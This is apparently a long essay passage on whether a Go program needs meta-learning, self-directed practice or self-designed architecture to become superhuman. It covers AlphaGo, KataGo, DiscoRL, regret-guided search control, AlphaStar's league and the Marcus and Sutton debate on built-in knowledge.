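Go self-play meets only one of the conditions. REINFORCE, the training rule that improved AlphaGo's 2016 policy network, also trains the agent in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, but that agent has a memory and its training episodes come from many different environments. AlphaGo's network had no memory and played a single game with fixed rules. Its opponents varied, but they were all earlier versions of itself, and it could not carry what it learned about one of them into the next game.

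A Go network could learn to adapt if it had a memory that lasted for a whole match and trained against opponents with very different weaknesses. If it were rewarded for winning the match, it would benefit from using the first game to find out what the opponent does badly. AlphaGo was never trained with that reward, so there is little reason to expect that it developed this ability by accident.

### Millions of games

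AlphaGo Zero played roughly five million games in its three-day run, which the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called "vastly more" than Lee Sedol had played to become a champion, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) estimates that Lee had played around 50,000 games in his lifetime. Lee was 33 when he played AlphaGo, so this would be about five games a day since the age of five, which seems high but possible. By that estimate, AlphaGo Zero played about 100 times as many games as Lee in its three-day run, and nearly 600 times as many in its longer run of 29 million games.

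The comparison looks even worse for AlphaGo Zero early in training. If it played at a steady pace, it matched Lee's total of 50,000 games in about 45 minutes. After three hours, it had played about 200,000 games and was still chasing captures like a beginner.

But counting games exaggerates the difference between the learners, because Lee did not start from nothing. Silver and colleagues point out that people accumulated knowledge of Go over thousands of years and millions of games, and condensed it into patterns, proverbs and books. A professional learns much of this from teachers before playing a serious game. AlphaGo Zero had to rediscover it, so in a sense its games should be compared with the whole history of Go rather than with one player's career. A person also starts learning Go already able to see shapes, make plans and follow an explanation.

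Counting games understates how much AlphaGo Zero learned from each one, though, because it ran a large search before every move. A professional also reads ahead, but examines far fewer positions.

Meta-learning could reduce the number of games a program needs, roughly as education does for a human, by using experience of other tasks to learn Go faster. It could also help when the task changes slightly. In Go, White receives extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second. AlphaGo's value network had trained only with a komi of 7.5, so when DeepMind tested the program in handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones, it kept the 7.5 points and used a non-standard handicap system. A professional who hears that komi is now 5.5 can account for the two-point difference immediately.

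To get these savings, the learner must first practise on a wide range of other tasks. That is worthwhile if there will be many new tasks, or if practice is expensive, as it is for a robot that breaks things. If the only task is a game that a computer can play against itself millions of times in three days, it may be more efficient just to play those millions of games.

### Is skill the same as the ability to acquire it?

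Lake and colleagues used Go to argue that machines still learned very differently from people. They found it impressive that Lee could compete with AlphaGo after so few games, and asked what it would take to build a professional-level program that learned from only 50,000 games. They also stressed that people can use what they know for new purposes. A strong player can play sensibly straight away on a board of an unusual size, whereas AlphaGo's networks were built and trained for one size.

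François Chollet (2019) similarly argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. By this measure, a program that becomes superhuman at Go after 29 million games might be less intelligent than a child who learns to play badly in an afternoon.

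How efficiently a program learned is irrelevant if the question is what it needs to beat champions. A game of Go is scored the same way however much the players have practised. Lee Sedol lost four games out of five to AlphaGo, whether its strength came from insight or from an enormous amount of practice.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't really answer Chollet, who was defining intelligence, not playing strength. Both sides agree that superhuman skill doesn't require an efficient learner, and this is why Chollet thought skill was the wrong thing to measure. Their predictions would differ only if the conditions changed, for example if a professional and an AlphaGo-style program had a week to prepare for a new version of Go and the program could play only a hundred practice games. I would expect the professional to win easily. If the program had unlimited self-play during that week, I would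 bet on the program.

Chollet's measure also has to account for what each learner knew beforehand, and nobody has a good way to convert a human's inherited knowledge and general education into a number of Go games. AlphaGo Zero certainly learned less efficiently per game than a human, but the figure of 100 lifetimes doesn't measure how much less.

### Learning rules that people did not write

There is some reason to expect that machines could improve on people's learning rules. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, note that people often adapt algorithms from other kinds of machine learning for reinforcement learning, even though these algorithms are not ideal for it. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, wrote that it was still an open question whether a machine could find alternatives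 to basic concepts such as the value function.

Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at DeepMind published a discovered learning rule that could compete with the best human-designed ones. Their method, DiscoRL, replaces the usual hand-written loss with a second network, the meta-network.

1. Many agents play different games at the same time. Each has its own network, which outputs moves and some extra predictions.
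2. The meta-network takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for them. The agent's weights then move towards those targets.
3. The system estimates how well the updated agents perform and calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have made them do better. It makes that change and repeats the process.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so the agents learn nothing useful from its first rule. Nobody specifies what the extra predictions should mean, but in the finished rule they carried information about what would happen later, such as large rewards and how uncertain the agent's choice of action would be.

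The team discovered the first version, Disco57, by training on 57 Atari games, then tested it on two sets of games it had not trained on, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They added those to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the state of the art on several difficult benchmarks, and that it improved with more, and more varied, training games. This fits Gwern's argument that automating such choices should help. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores.

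Later work suggests that the advantage depends on the conditions. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried to discover a rule with much less computation by replacing human-designed games with 16 small environments generated by random neural networks. Gaspard compared the result with Disco103, the untrained meta-network, and the human-designed DQN. The table gives average scores on six human-designed tasks, where higher is better.

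| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN's rule beat the untrained one on every task, so training on even random environments can improve a learning rule. But DQN's hand-written rule beat Disco103's discovered one on four of the six tasks, so a discovered rule isn't automatically better in unfamiliar conditions. The comparison isn't a fair test of Disco103 at its best, because Gaspard used small networks that read the game's memory instead of the screen and trained them for 4 million steps, while DeepMind's Atari tests used image-based networks and 200 million steps.

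*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested how agents trained with DiscoRL cope when the controls are reversed or the rewards are moved partway through a simple game called Catch. On an 8 by 8 grid, agents without the extra predictions recovered slightly faster from both changes. On a 16 by 16 grid they did far worse, even when nothing changed, so they may never have learned the larger game properly. The extra predictions seem to matter more for learning difficult tasks than for adapting to changes.

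Another approach is to have a language model write the learning algorithm. In one prompt, *DiscoGen* (2026) asks for an algorithm that does well on Breakout, Freeway and hidden games. An automatic improvement process produced this prompt, which includes the advice that balanced gains on both known games carry over best.

None of DiscoRL's listed benchmarks is a two-player board game. The closest is Sokoban, which has no opponent. DiscoRL's learning rule comes from environments that stay the same while the agent learns. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises this as a problem for cooperating with a teammate who is also learning, but it would also affect Go. In self-play the opponent improves whenever the learner does, so a rule that works well on Atari might be unstable in Go.

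AlphaGo Zero would also be harder for a discovered learning rule to improve on than an ordinary Atari agent. An Atari agent has to learn from occasional rewards which of its actions were good, and a better rule can help a lot with that. AlphaGo Zero's search already provides a detailed target for every move. A discovered rule might still reduce the millions of games it needs, perhaps by making better use of each search, but nobody has shown this for Go.

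## Does it have to direct its own practice?

A Go program can become superhuman without choosing what to practise. AlphaGo Zero got all its practice from self-play, under conditions people set in advance. Experiments on small boards suggest that a program learns somewhat better if it goes back to positions it misjudged, but a simple written rule can pick those positions.

### How self-play works as practice

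Self-play gives the learner an opponent of about its own strength. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, so the results don't help her tell good moves from bad ones. The result of a game between equals carries one bit of information, as much as a coin toss, while the result of a game that one side wins 99% of the time carries about 0.08 bits. AlphaGo Zero always faced itself, so its games stayed informative from random play to superhuman strength, and nobody had to adjust the difficulty.

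People decided almost everything else about how it practiced. Silver and colleagues started every game from the empty board and added the same proportion of random noise to the search at every move. The best network so far played batches of 25,000 games against itself. Training drew positions at random from the latest 500,000 games, so it was as likely to draw a position the network already handled well as one it still misjudged.

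The 2016 self-play network didn't choose its opponents either. Silver and colleagues had it play randomly picked earlier versions of itself, adding a new one to the pool after every 500 rounds of training, so that it wouldn't learn to beat only its latest version. A player directing her own practice might have looked for the opponents who gave her the most trouble.

During training, a worse prediction usually leads to a larger change in the weights, but it doesn't make the program play more games in which the same mistake could come up. AlphaGo Zero was bad at ladders until late in its training, and throughout that time it kept playing whole games from the empty board.

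AlphaGo Zero automatically adjusted one training setting, the threshold for resigning games that looked hopeless, which it did to save time. It played a tenth of its training games to the end anyway, to check how often it would have resigned a game it could have won, and moved the threshold to keep that share below 5%. The program was responding to its own errors, but people had decided which errors to track and what to change in response.

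### Did self-play make AlphaGo superhuman?

Gwern credits self-play with taking AlphaGo from professional to superhuman strength. The 2016 paper supports a narrower claim, that self-play mattered mainly because it produced the games used to train the value network. In that version, the search took its move suggestions from the network trained to imitate human players.

The full program won 95% of its games against a version without the value network, but part of the network's benefit came from the number of games it was trained on. When Silver and colleagues trained a value network on 160,000 human games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. With 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234. A network that never improved could also have produced 30 million games, but the improvement did help. A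 value network trained on the self-play network's games worked better in AlphaGo than one trained on the imitation network's games.

The 2015 program was not clearly superhuman either. On a single machine, it was rated just below Fan Hui. Without the value network, its rating was nearly 500 points lower. So in that version, self-play raised AlphaGo from well below professional level to about that level.

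Gwern's claim fits the later versions better. AlphaGo's rating rose by about 600 points after its value network trained on games played with the full search, although the version that faced Lee Sedol also had larger networks and faster hardware. AlphaGo Zero then went from random play to superhuman strength by self-play alone. Self-play can achieve even more than Gwern said, but people wrote the training schedule in this case.

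### KataGo's cheaper practice

People can save a lot of computation by redesigning the practice. Wu (2020) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo passed the strength of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on about 27 GPUs. That equals 1.4 years on a single GPU, about a fiftieth of the 74 years for ELF. The practice methods account for only part of the saving, since the network's design and hand-made input features also contributed.

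One of these methods resolves a conflict in training the network's two outputs, the value estimate and the move probabilities. A game has only one result, so the value estimate improves most from many quick games. The move probabilities improve only if the search is deep enough to find something the network missed. At first, KataGo ran a full search of 600 simulations on a random quarter of its turns and a quick search of 100 on the rest, and it trained only on the positions with a full search. The average turn took 225 simulations, so KataGo could play about 2.7 games with the computation needed for one game of full searches.

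Wu also changed how KataGo tries unlikely moves. Random noise sometimes leads the search to a good move that the network had overlooked, but if the first evaluation is poor, the search may drop the move at once. KataGo therefore guarantees each move it has tried from the current position at least

√(2 · P · N)

visits, where P is the move's probability after the noise and N is the number of visits so far to all moves. With a P of 1%, a move gets at least four visits by the time the search has made 600. Most such moves really are bad, so KataGo removes the extra visits before it trains the network to imitate the search.

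KataGo also gets more specific feedback than AlphaGo Zero did. Its network predicts who will own each point of the board at the end of the game, as well as who will win. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, its largest ownership errors are in that corner. The result alone wouldn't show which part of the board it misjudged.

Finally, KataGo practises on boards of several sizes and under varying rules, including different values of komi, so a single network can handle all of them. AlphaGo's value network had trained with only one komi. Wu's changes greatly reduced the computation needed for practice, though KataGo still played 4.2 million games in those 19 days. They did not make the practice self-directed, because KataGo picks the sizes and rules at random, not according to which it plays worst.

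### Choosing where games start

Deciding which positions to practise from is closer to what a human player does. Researchers call this search control. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) introduces Go-Exploit, a version of AlphaZero that starts many of its training games from positions picked at random from an archive of earlier games or searches. The rest start from the normal opening position.

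AlphaZero varies its moves mainly near the start of a game, so it explores later positions poorly. Full games are also long, and each gives the value estimate only one result to learn from. In 9 by 9 Go, Go-Exploit completed at least 1.96 times as many games as AlphaZero with the same amount of training data.

Trudeau and Bowling tested four versions of Go-Exploit in 9 by 9 Go. A third of the way through training, the four versions won 75% to 80% of their games against AlphaZero. At the end of training they won 64% to 67%, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 100 to 120 Elo points. Go-Exploit also predicted the results of games that began from the empty board more accurately than AlphaZero did, even though AlphaZero had trained only on such games.

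KataGo also varies its starting positions, by playing the first few moves straight from its policy network and sometimes branching off from an earlier game. When Trudeau and Bowling added these methods to AlphaZero in Connect Four, it learned slightly faster, but Go-Exploit helped much more.

Go-Exploit picks from its archive at random, so it doesn't concentrate on weaknesses. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, developed a method that does. Regret-Guided Search Control (RGSC) calculates a position's regret, which is the average of

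(V − z)²

over the rest of the game. V is the search's estimate for the move it chose, and z is the final result.

Suppose a program rates its chances at +0.8 for five moves, then at −0.9 for the last five, and loses, so z is −1. The squared errors are 1.8² = 3.24 for each of the first five moves and 0.01 for each of the last five. The regret is about 1.6 for the position ten moves from the end and 0.01 for the one five moves from the end, so RGSC would go back to the earlier position. You can't tell from a high regret whether the first estimates were wrong or the program played badly from a good position, but both are worth practising.

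A search also examines many positions that never occur in the game, so they have no result to compare with. RGSC ranks these positions by their likely regret, using an extra output of the network. Predicting the regret itself worked less well, because most positions have almost none and a position's regret falls once the program has trained on it. The highest-ranked position from a game can enter a list of 100 positions, and half of training games start from a position on that list. The chance of picking a position is proportional to the tenth power of its regret, so a position with twice the regret is picked about 1,000 times as often.

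The table gives the results after training, including win rates against KataGo in Go, the Ludii system's player in Othello and MoHex in Hex.

| Game | RGSC's Elo lead over AlphaZero | RGSC's Elo lead over Go-Exploit | AlphaZero's win rate | Go-Exploit's win rate | RGSC's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 Go | 76 | 96 | 45.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| 10 by 10 Othello | 70 | 50 | 51.7% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
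| 11 by 11 Hex | 84 | 122 | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

A lead of 76 Elo points means winning about 61% of games. The results for Go-Exploit are inconsistent. It did better than AlphaZero against all three outside programs, but its Elo rating was lower than AlphaZero's in Go and Hex. These ratings come from games against a single earlier AlphaZero network, and Tsai and colleagues trained each method only twice for each game, so small differences mean little. RGSC's results are more convincing because it came first on both measures in every game. But with these small networks, each round of training in Go took about 25% longer for RGSC than for AlphaZero, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that.

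RGSC also helped a program that was already strong. Tsai and colleagues took a larger network for 9 by 9 Go, which won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network with the same number of layers, and trained it for about another tenth of the original time. Its win rate rose to 78.2% with RGSC, compared with 70.2% with ordinary AlphaZero training and 69.2% with Go-Exploit. RGSC added only about 3% to the time per round for a network of this size.

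In one position that RGSC kept returning to, White could win only by creating a seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first in the disputed area loses stones. The program's win rate from that position rose from 47% to over 90% within a few rounds of training. It also rose from 47% to 85% in another position with the same structure, so the program had learned more than one sequence of moves.

This resembles a professional noticing a weakness and working on it, except that RGSC only finds individual positions and doesn't identify what they have in common. It can also miss a weakness that both sides share. If neither side ever finds the move that kills a group, the group survives in every game, and the results seem to confirm that it was safe. The regret then stays close to zero, so RGSC is unlikely to select the position for practice.

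### The hardest Go problem

In 2019 David Wu trained KataGo on a position that exposed weaknesses common to all the strong programs. The position is the 120th problem in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection Inoue Dosetsu Inseki compiled in 1713, and many people consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Black plays first, and the task is to find the result of perfect play by both sides. Fights between huge groups leave no margin for error, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later. People had studied the problem for many years and published several books about it without settling the answer.

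Wu described the experiment on the blog of his employer, the trading firm Jane Street. Strong Go programs, including KataGo, missed many of the problem's key moves. Thomas Redecker, who had helped write a modern analysis of the problem, had publicised these failures. Wu contacted him and then trained KataGo on the problem for a week, starting from its strongest network.

About 70% of the new training games started from positions in the problem. The other 30% were ordinary games, which Wu included to keep KataGo good at normal play. About a sixth of the games on the problem began from its first position, and the rest began from positions in human solutions or in lines that KataGo had come to prefer. KataGo wasn't told which moves people thought were best, but the choice of positions still gave it some help by leading it to lines that people had found worth studying.

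Solving the problem requires the best possible score, not just a win. Wu therefore set the komi in each starting position to KataGo's current estimate of what would make the game even, plus a little random variation, so a one-point mistake could lose the game. Wu also trained the network more on positions where its move probabilities differed most from the search's choices. This selects positions by error, as RGSC does, but only from those KataGo had already played.

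During the week, KataGo kept switching between lines that people already knew. It found the guzumi, one of the strangest moves in the human solution, only in the last few days. By the end, it could detect when a single liberty mattered in the major fights. It confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had found and identified a few apparent mistakes in their side variations.

KataGo also suggested three new moves in the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, but with the new moves KataGo estimated that White would win by 2, or at least by 1. The margin is uncertain partly because KataGo did not support the Japanese rules. Early human analysis seemed to support the new moves, though it fell well short of a proof. KataGo still misjudged some lines badly, and in others it needed tens of thousands of simulations to find what seemed to be the right move.

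The training took a week on 28 GPUs, more than a third as long as the 19-day run that had taken KataGo from random play to superhuman strength. Wu did not report how much strength, if any, KataGo lost in ordinary games, but the 30% of ordinary games in the training presumably limited the loss. Specialised training without such a mixture can make a network much weaker outside its specialty. One network on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page trained only on 9 by 9 positions, including many that the main networks had evaluated wrongly. It is probably one of the strongest KataGo networks on that board, but its developers warn that it "will have forgotten how to evaluate other sizes accurately".

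Wu's experiment suggests that noticing a weakness can be harder for a program than fixing it. KataGo could not handle the problem after self-play, but much the same kind of self-play largely fixed this once Wu had chosen the starting positions. People noticed the weakness by drawing on centuries of Go knowledge from outside KataGo's own games. A program that directed its own practice would have needed some other warning sign, such as a very long search that overturned its first estimate. People have continued to choose some of KataGo's practice. In December 2022, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, its main training run began to include hand-written positions aimed at a known weakness.

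But KataGo was already superhuman in ordinary games when it failed at this problem. It needed the extra training only for this one unusual position.

### AlphaStar's league

Plain self-play is less reliable in some other games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, needed a more elaborate set of opponents. StarCraft players can't see everything their opponent is doing, and a plan that beats one strategy may lose to another. The same thing happens in rock, paper, scissors. If the first version of a program always plays rock, the second can learn to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. The fourth version is then no better than the first, even though each version beats the one before it.

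DeepMind's remedy was to train a league of programs. The main agents trained against themselves and against saved versions of other agents, playing more games against the ones that often beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, even if this made them bad at playing anyone else. The main agents then had to learn to defend against attacks on those weaknesses.

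AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in 2019, above 99.8% of ranked human players, but it was not clearly superhuman. Wu, writing for Jane Street, suggested that AlphaStar's remaining weaknesses and the blind spots of Go programs may have similar causes, including too little exploration of certain strategies.

The league automates part of what Wu did by hand for KataGo. An exploiter can find a weakness by winning games, without anyone pointing it out. But people recognised that plain self-play was not enough, invented the exploiters and wrote the rules for choosing opponents. Exploiters are also as narrow as the agents they play against, since they learn only to win at StarCraft.

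AlphaGo Zero did not need a league to beat the best human players. In Go, a player who beats a strong opponent can usually beat weaker ones too, so learning to beat the latest version of itself made AlphaGo Zero stronger against almost everyone.

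## Does it have to design its own architecture?

A Go program can become superhuman with an architecture that people designed. AlphaGo could not change how many layers its networks had or how signals passed between those layers. But the design greatly affected its strength, and people used general reasoning, which AlphaGo lacked, to find good designs.

### What a better network was worth

AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero both use convolutional networks. Each layer applies the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board, so a network that learns a shape in one place can recognise it in another. The version that beat Lee Sedol had 12 convolutional layers in a plain stack and used separate networks for policy and value.

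AlphaGo Zero uses a residual network, a design DeepMind took from image recognition. The network groups its layers into blocks and adds each block's input to its output. Each block then only has to learn a correction to its input, which makes much deeper networks practical to train. The smaller version of AlphaGo Zero has 20 blocks, or about 40 layers. According to *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021), residual networks then became the standard for Go programs, which mostly use 20 or 40 blocks.

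AlphaGo Zero also had a new training method, so its win over the older program doesn't show how much the architecture helped. To find out, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. The networks were either plain or residual, and had either separate or joint outputs for policy and value. Each played using AlphaGo Zero's search, with five seconds a move. The residual design added more than 600 Elo points, and joining the outputs added about 600 more.

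A 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games. A network with both improvements should lose only about one game in 1,000 to a network with neither. The joint network was slightly worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting the winner. Silver and colleagues credit the joint network's gain partly to its speed but more to its shared representation.

The comparison has two limits. The residual network was deeper as well as differently connected, so its depth may account for some of the 600 points. All four networks also learned from games that the best design had produced, whereas a program with the old design would have had to learn from its own games, which would probably have been worse.

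Even so, the old design beat Lee Sedol when it ran on 48 TPUs. The new design made the program far stronger on four TPUs. Better architecture therefore reduced the hardware needed for superhuman play, but a program could reach that level with the old design.

### KataGo's small improvements

Many modest changes let KataGo use one-fiftieth of the computation ELF OpenGo used. Wu measured the effects of several changes by removing one at a time and training for about two days. The table's last column shows how much longer KataGo had to train to reach the same strength without each change.

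| What Wu removed | Elo points lost | Training time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing quick and full searches | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Extra visits for unlikely moves, and their removal before training | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Inputs and shortcuts specific to Go | 161 | 1.55 times |

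Multiplying the six factors gives about a ninefold saving, well short of fiftyfold. Wu thinks this is an underestimate because some of the changes were still becoming more useful when the test runs ended. Differences in how the teams built their systems probably explain some of the remaining gap.

Global pooling is the clearest change to the architecture itself. An ordinary convolutional layer in KataGo combines each point only with its immediate neighbours, so information takes many layers to cross the board. Global pooling calculates the average and maximum of some of the network's features over the whole board and passes the results to every point. This helps with ko, where players could keep recapturing the same stone forever if the rules didn't make them move elsewhere before retaking it. The best move in one corner may therefore depend on the threats in another. Wu also notes that strong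 players prefer simple moves when winning and complicated ones when losing, which requires judging the game as a whole.

Wu also saved computation by starting with a small network and replacing it with larger ones as training went on. By Wu's measure, the first network took about 1/24 as much computation to run as the last. Starting small makes sense because a program that is still learning to capture stones gains little from a large network. The idea came from an earlier program, Leela Zero.

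Most of these changes would also work in other games, and none of them needed a new theory of Go. But each one exists because somebody noticed that AlphaZero's method wasted something and thought of a fix.

### Letting a machine choose the numbers

DeepMind left one part of the design work to a machine, the Bayesian optimiser that tuned some of AlphaGo's settings. According to *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, it tested each combination of settings in 50 games against a version whose settings stayed fixed. Fifty games give only a rough win rate, with a typical error of about 7 percentage points. The optimiser's statistical model allowed for this. For any untested combination, it gave both an estimated win rate and the uncertainty of that estimate. The optimiser then tested the combination with the highest expected improvement:

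EI(θ) = E[max(f(θ) − f*, 0)]

Here θ is a combination of settings, f(θ) is its unknown win rate, and f* is a target, usually the best win rate found so far. Suppose f* is 60%. A combination that is almost certain to win 61% of its games has an expected improvement of 1 percentage point. A second combination is equally likely to win 45% or 65%. Its average is only 55%, but it has an even chance of a 5-point gain, so its expected improvement is 2.5 points. The optimiser would therefore test the second combination. After a few hundred tests, it would return the combination with the best estimated win rate.

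Before the match with Lee Sedol, tuning the search settings raised AlphaGo's win rate against its untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in another. Tuning the formula for search time gave a 66.5% win rate against a version that spent 30 seconds on every move. The paper's abstract reports 66.5% as the result of tuning the latest AlphaGo before the match, but the detailed results list that figure under the time formula. Each of these gains is worth roughly 100 Elo points, and the team kept the improvements in later versions.

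Tuning helped even more with the fast players that generated training games. These players had only about a quarter of a second per move, and their best settings were very different from the usual ones. Finding those settings added 129 to 300 Elo points in four key versions.

The optimiser only adjusted numbers, but changing a number can sometimes have nearly the same effect as removing part of a program. One setting controlled the balance between rollouts and the value network. As the program developed, the optimiser gave the value network more and more weight, which eventually led the team to drop rollouts. The optimiser could not have added rollouts to a program that had none.

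DeepMind didn't use the optimiser on the networks' architecture. The team concentrated on settings for playing games because they already had fairly reliable ways to tune the networks by hand.

### Tuning during training

Testing settings that affect training takes much more computation, because each test may need a complete training run. Wu, Wei and Wu (2020), in *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training*, avoided this by adjusting two settings while the program was learning. One was the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. The other was x, which multiplies (z − v)², the first term of AlphaGo Zero's loss. In AlphaGo Zero, x is 1. A higher value puts more emphasis on predicting the result of the game and less on predicting the search's choices.

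Researchers trained 16 networks at once. The networks played one another, and each learned from all the games. After each round, a tournament ranked the networks, and copies of the top three replaced the bottom three. The copies' settings were then multiplied by 0.8 or 1.2. Over time, useful settings tended to replace harmful ones.

Training 16 networks instead of one adds little computation, because AlphaZero's method uses most of its computation to play games. ELF OpenGo used 2,000 GPUs for self-play and only eight for training. Sixteen times as much training would have needed 120 more GPUs, an increase of about 6%.

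In 9 by 9 Go, the best network in the population usually beat eight AlphaZero networks that had trained separately with different settings. The learning rate rose at first, then fell to about a tenth of its starting value by halfway through training. People had already settled on a similar schedule by hand.

On the full board, the method reached a win rate of up to 74% against ELF OpenGo, compared with 47% for an ordinary network that had stopped improving. The better settings may not explain the whole difference of about 200 Elo points, because playing against 15 other networks also gives a program more varied practice than playing against itself.

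Neither form of tuning changed the network's architecture. In a full architecture search, a program would propose a design, train it, test it, and use the result to choose the next design. KataGo's original run took 1.4 GPU-years, so testing 100 designs with runs of that size would take 140 GPU-years, nearly twice what ELF OpenGo used in total.

A test that takes less computation is to train each design on the same existing games. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) used 500,000 ELF OpenGo games to compare residual networks with mobile networks, a more efficient type of design from image recognition. The trained networks then played each other in a tournament. A program could run many such comparisons automatically, but here a person chose the candidates.

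### Was it really "without human knowledge"?

DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero has "without Human Knowledge" in its title and describes the program as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought this was misleading. His paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats the abilities of a person or machine as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have little more than experience and a minimal rule for learning from it.

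People gave AlphaGo Zero its tree search, its convolutional layers, the rules of Go, and a way of using the board's symmetries. Many of the people who built it, including Fan Hui, also knew Go well.

Marcus contrasts AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari games, which had no tree search and no built-in rules. He suspects that the Atari system would have played Go badly, and infers that AlphaGo Zero owes some of its strength to what people built in. He was guessing, because he had no results from testing the Atari system on Go. But AlphaGo Zero's network was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without its search, which is stronger evidence for his conclusion.

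DeepMind's claim is easier to defend if "knowledge" means knowledge of Go. The paper defines domain knowledge as whatever someone would have to replace before the program could learn another game of the same general kind. Tree search doesn't count by that definition, because AlphaZero used the same search for chess and shogi. DeepMind (2017) also said that the system starts with a neural network that "knows nothing about the game of Go". That is true of a network with random weights, but not of the whole program, which includes the rules and a good method for looking ahead.

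So "tabula rasa" was an exaggeration, but the result was still important. The program needed neither human games nor human advice about good moves, and many people had expected it to need both.

Later programs have weakened some of Marcus's other points. He wrote that AlphaGo Zero might need retraining from scratch for a different board size, but KataGo uses one network for several sizes. He also pointed out that people had to supply the rules, which MuZero's search doesn't need. However, people designed both changes, and MuZero kept the hand-written search. These programs show that networks can be more flexible than AlphaGo Zero's, but they don't show that flexibility comes from experience alone.

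Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a different lesson from the history of game programs in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, but that general methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually do better. He named search and learning as the two most important of these methods.

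So Marcus's main example of built-in structure is also one of Sutton's two general methods, and AlphaGo Zero can support both arguments. Sutton is right that the program became stronger as DeepMind removed human games, hand-made inputs and rollouts, but Marcus is right that people still had to decide that a Go program should search, choose the kind of search and connect it to a suitable network.

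Marcus and Sutton disagree more clearly about whether to build in knowledge of a particular subject. KataGo's inputs include liberties and ladders, and without its Go-specific features it needed 1.55 times as much training. This favours Marcus if computation is scarce. ELF OpenGo came fairly close to KataGo's strength without those features by using far more computation, as Sutton would expect.

Marcus thinks his criticism of the blank-slate claim is strong, but he regards the case for building in more knowledge as weaker, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of built-in knowledge help across many problems.

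### Where the general reasoning was

The people who designed AlphaGo used general reasoning to do it. One problem in the Bayesian tuning shows how their work differed from the optimiser's.

The team wanted AlphaGo to change the balance between its value network and its rollouts as the game went on. They wrote a formula with one number for the balance at the start and another for how quickly it changed. They failed to tune the two numbers by hand. The optimiser also had trouble, because the best value of each number depended on the other.

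When they plotted the results, they noticed that the good combinations all gave almost the same balance at around move 150. They also knew that AlphaGo's self-play games were usually decided between moves 150 and 200, so they rewrote the formula to start from the balance at move 150 instead of move 0. The two numbers no longer depended on each other, and the optimiser could tune them easily.

The optimiser was very good at searching the space people had given it, but it was people who recognised that the space was badly arranged, explained why, and replaced it. They did this by connecting a pattern in a graph with a fact about how games of Go are decided, which is a small example of reasoning about an unfamiliar problem.

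People used general reasoning to design AlphaGo, but the finished player neither had nor needed it. The player used the formula in every game but contained no information about why the formula had its final form.

AlphaGo's history shows that its makers used general reasoning, but not that they had to. A blind search through possible programs could in principle find the same design. But most random changes to a program break it, and testing even a sensible change can take days of training. With realistic amounts of computation, someone or something has to judge which changes are worth trying.

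### Rebuilding AlphaGo with AI coding tools

By 2026, AI models could do some of this design work. Eric Jang, a former robotics researcher at Google, rebuilt AlphaGo with help from Anthropic's Claude, mainly Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In *AutoGo*, Jang describes the project as a way to study automated research. Go is a convenient test for this because games are easy to generate and results come quickly.

Jang asked Claude to run the experiments, which it did in two ways. Sometimes it repeatedly changed the program to improve a measurable result, such as the network's prediction error or the number of moves the program could process each second. Other times it ran a single experiment to answer a question. Jang used both approaches on the network's architecture and on self-play.

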